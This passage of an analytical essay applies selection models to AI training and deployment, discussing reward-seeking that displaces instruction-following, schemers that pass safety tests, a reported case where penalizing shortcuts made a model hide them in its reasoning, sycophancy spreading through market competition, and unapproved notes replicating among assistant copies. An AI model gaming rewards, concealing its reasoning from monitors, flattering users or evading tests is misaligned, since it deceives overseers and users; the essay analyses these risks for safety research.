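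The analogy with selection helps explain why the amount of reinforcement learning matters. Suppose instruction-following starts with 90% of the influence in a network and reward-seeking with 10%, and their shares change as variants' shares do in the replicator equation. If instruction-following does 1% worse than reward-seeking in each round, it still has 77% after 100 rounds, but less than 6% after 500. Real networks needn't follow this equation, but the example shows how a motive that starts strong can keep most of its influence under light training and lose it under heavy training. The example also assumes that the network discovers how to earn the extra reward. Many current models may never try certain shortcuts in training, in which case training can't strengthen them.

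Developers add another round of selection when they test a model before release. For example, they might offer an agent a real, high reward for a harmful act. A pure reward-seeker takes the reward and reveals its motive, and the developers can then retrain it. An agent that wants influence in deployment declines the reward, as does a competent schemer. The test is useful against pure reward-seekers, but repeated use could leave developers with the kinds of agent that are better at passing tests.

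A weakness of the model is its broad definition of a motive. If X can be any property of an action, every network can be described as a collection of motives to do exactly what it does. This is the old problem that any behaviour can be said to maximize something. The model's proponent accepts this and considers it useful to describe rigid habits and long-term goals in the same terms. But the diagram alone then rules out very little, and its predictions about new situations depend mostly on the assumptions used to break ties between motives. Training may also depend on its own history in a way that the diagram leaves out. An early penalty might stop a network from ever trying a shortcut again, even if a subtler version would later have been rewarded.

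Direct evidence supports the model's starting point, that selection acts on what developers score. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In one small training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also acted on the AI's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the AI took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

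### Competition among deployed systems

Selection could continue after training, as companies and customers decide which systems to keep, copy and build on. Dan Hendrycks made this argument in 2023. As Hendrycks sets it out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
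3. Advanced AI systems will therefore tend to be selfish, which will erode human control.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour that spreads a system or its close relatives at others' expense, whatever the system intends, so the argument needs no claim about goals inside a network. For the second premise, Hendrycks relies on three conditions much like Lewontin's: systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and different variants spread at different rates. How strongly these conditions hold matters more than whether they hold at all, and Hendrycks calls the argument a question of degree.

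AI systems clearly vary in 2026. Cheng reports, for example, that Google's Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. But a million copies of one model are still a single variant, and different companies independently develop only a small number of leading models. Chance would have a large effect on which traits spread in a biological population with so few distinct types, and the same should hold for AI systems.

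Later systems also resemble earlier ones. Hendrycks says this happens through direct copying, further training of an existing model, the reuse of successful designs and data, and the imitation of one system by another. Cheng's comparison is also slight evidence for this condition, because the difference is between families of models. But the resemblance is loose. In October 2026, no current model had matched the older Gemini 3.1 Pro on this ability. Developers can also deliberately change a trait between versions, which no animal parent can do.

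The third condition holds as well, since companies run popular models on more computers and retire unpopular ones. But selection favours a particular trait only if the trait is correlated with how widely a system spreads. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect this correlation for self-preservation, deception and the pursuit of power, but no measurements. Usefulness and low cost are much more obviously connected with popularity.

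Price's equation can separate the effects of selection and transmission on the spread of a harmful trait. Suppose half of all use goes to assistants that flatter their users and half to candid ones. From one generation of models to the next, the use of flattering assistants grows 10% more than that of candid ones. By itself, this raises flattery's share from 50% to 52.4%. If developers also make one in ten of the flattering assistants' successors candid, the share falls to 47.1%. The selection term, which reflects customers' choices, is +2.4 percentage points, and the transmission term, which reflects developers' corrections, is −5.2. If developers corrected only one in twenty of these successors each generation, flattery would settle at 45% of all use. To eliminate it, they would have to correct at least one in eleven.

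Whether selection on AI systems counts as breeding or natural selection depends on who chooses the trait. When developers train a model to be candid, or refuse to release one that isn't, they are breeding. The distinction matters because breeding can favour docility. *The Selfish Machine* suggests that people might expect intelligent aliens to want to dominate because natural selection may well have shaped the aliens. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system whose breeders consistently reject systems that show signs of wanting to dominate.

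But breeders can reject only the traits they notice. According to Cheng, when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, nobody knew how well it could control its written reasoning, because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. So Google can't have chosen the model for its score on that benchmark. Selection on unmeasured traits works much like natural selection. If such a trait makes people use a model more, it can spread without anyone intending it, even though customers and developers choose deliberately.

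Competition can also select among the developers who act as breeders. A company that removes flattery from its assistant may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the second company grows and the first fails, the surviving developers will be those willing to keep flattery. As in the prisoner's dilemma, all of them might prefer a market in which everyone's assistants are candid. Hendrycks favors institutions that prevent some members of a society from gaining at the others' expense. A rule against flattery that covered every company would remove the advantage of keeping it.

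The first premise is weaker than the second while people control how AI systems are copied. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms usually used to explain cooperation among animals won't protect humans, because advanced AI systems would gain nothing by returning people's favours, would share little kinship with humans, and would eventually have no use for trade with them. But today's systems run on computers that people own, and they spread largely because people find them useful. A system that openly harmed its users would usually lose them, so selection favours at least the appearance of cooperation. Hendrycks's reasoning fits a later stage, when AI systems no longer depend on people to survive or be copied.

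Selection without a breeder could begin earlier, in a simpler form. Suppose all running copies of an assistant can read and add to a shared store of notes. A note that leads the copies reading it to write similar notes will multiply, even if it helps no user and no developer has approved it. The same would apply to whole systems if companies let AI agents decide which models to run, copy or train next. People could still breed such systems, but only if they inspected what spread and kept the power to stop it.
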